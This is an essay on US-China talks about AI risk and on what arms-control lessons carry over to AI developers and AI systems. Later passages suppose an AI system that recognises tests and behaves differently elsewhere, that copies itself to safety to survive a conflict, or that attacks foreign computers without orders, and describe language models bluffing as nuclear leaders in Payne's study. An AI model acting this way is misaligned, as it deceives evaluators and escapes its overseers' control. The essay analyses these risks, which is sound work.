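The United States and China held their first official talks about the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to a new round in May 2026 and opened it during trade negotiations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a further exchange. The White House said the exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese government said "in November", according to the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

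Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, said on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed their next meeting for 27 November. No published report has yet confirmed that the meeting took place.

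A channel between two countries could help if an AI system in one attacked computers in the other without orders, because the victim might otherwise assume a government was responsible. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, just as NATO would have called a real attack an exercise. An alert would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included technical details the victim could check.

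The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In 2022, Russia refused to explain its troop movements even though the Vienna Document required a reply within 48 hours. Without such a deadline, it would be harder to tell a refusal from a slow reply.

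In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent arrangement that draws on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, cover a narrow subject and benefit both sides. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The maritime meetings, like the Open Skies flights, were easiest to sustain when relations were tolerable.

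*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that US-China talks on AI would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect could lead China to reveal little, much as states keep out inspectors who might find targets.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking looks much like one who considers each carefully.

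### From states to AI developers and AI systems

Like states, AI companies have private information, since each knows more about its unfinished systems than its rivals do. A rival that overestimates those systems might shorten its own safety tests to keep up. Independent testing could correct the mistake, as Corona's satellite photographs corrected American overestimates of the Soviet missile force. But the Americans kept building missiles because of what the Soviets might build later, and companies could keep racing for the same reason.

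Disbelief is probably a problem for AI transparency too. A company that warns about its own technology may gain from looking powerful or from rules that burden its competitors, so listeners have reason to discount the warning, even if it is true. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles raised the same problem. Openness can also be exploited in AI, as it can between states, since a detailed report on how to defeat a system's safeguards helps people who want to misuse it.

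Schultz's argument carries over less well, because it depends on voters and an opposition party whose reactions foreigners can observe. A company has investors, customers and employees who might punish it for a broken promise, but they have less power over it than voters have over a government. An AI system might have no comparable audience.

Armies also mobilise slowly, which gives satellites time to photograph them. A developer can copy a finished AI system to other computers in hours, and satellites would not detect it. Data centres are easier to watch because they use a lot of electricity and take months or years to build, like the battleships that the great powers limited between the world wars. But counting data centres only shows how much computing power a developer has, and doesn't show how the developer will use it.

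A government's past conduct helps others judge its promises, but an AI system may have a record of only a few months, and an update can change how it behaves. Researchers can put the same system through the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible with a human leader. The results will mislead them if the system recognises the test and behaves differently elsewhere. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that AI has no equivalent of nuclear verification that could detect harmful outcomes before they occur.

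The bargaining model may not fit AI systems well, because it assumes that both sides lose by fighting. In the earlier example, states A and B would each lose 10 in a war, so they could still make a deal if their estimates differed by 15 percentage points. If B were an AI system that could copy itself to safety and lose nothing, the same disagreement would prevent a deal. More accurate information would then matter more, but nobody knows whether an AI system would value its survival or its losses in this way.

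In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI systems read each other's threats by having language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action, so Payne could see when it was bluffing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to concessions, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had shown that they meant what they said. Optimists about credible threats would hope for the opposite. But the war was imaginary, so nothing real was at stake for the models, and their behaviour may partly reflect the scenario Payne gave them.
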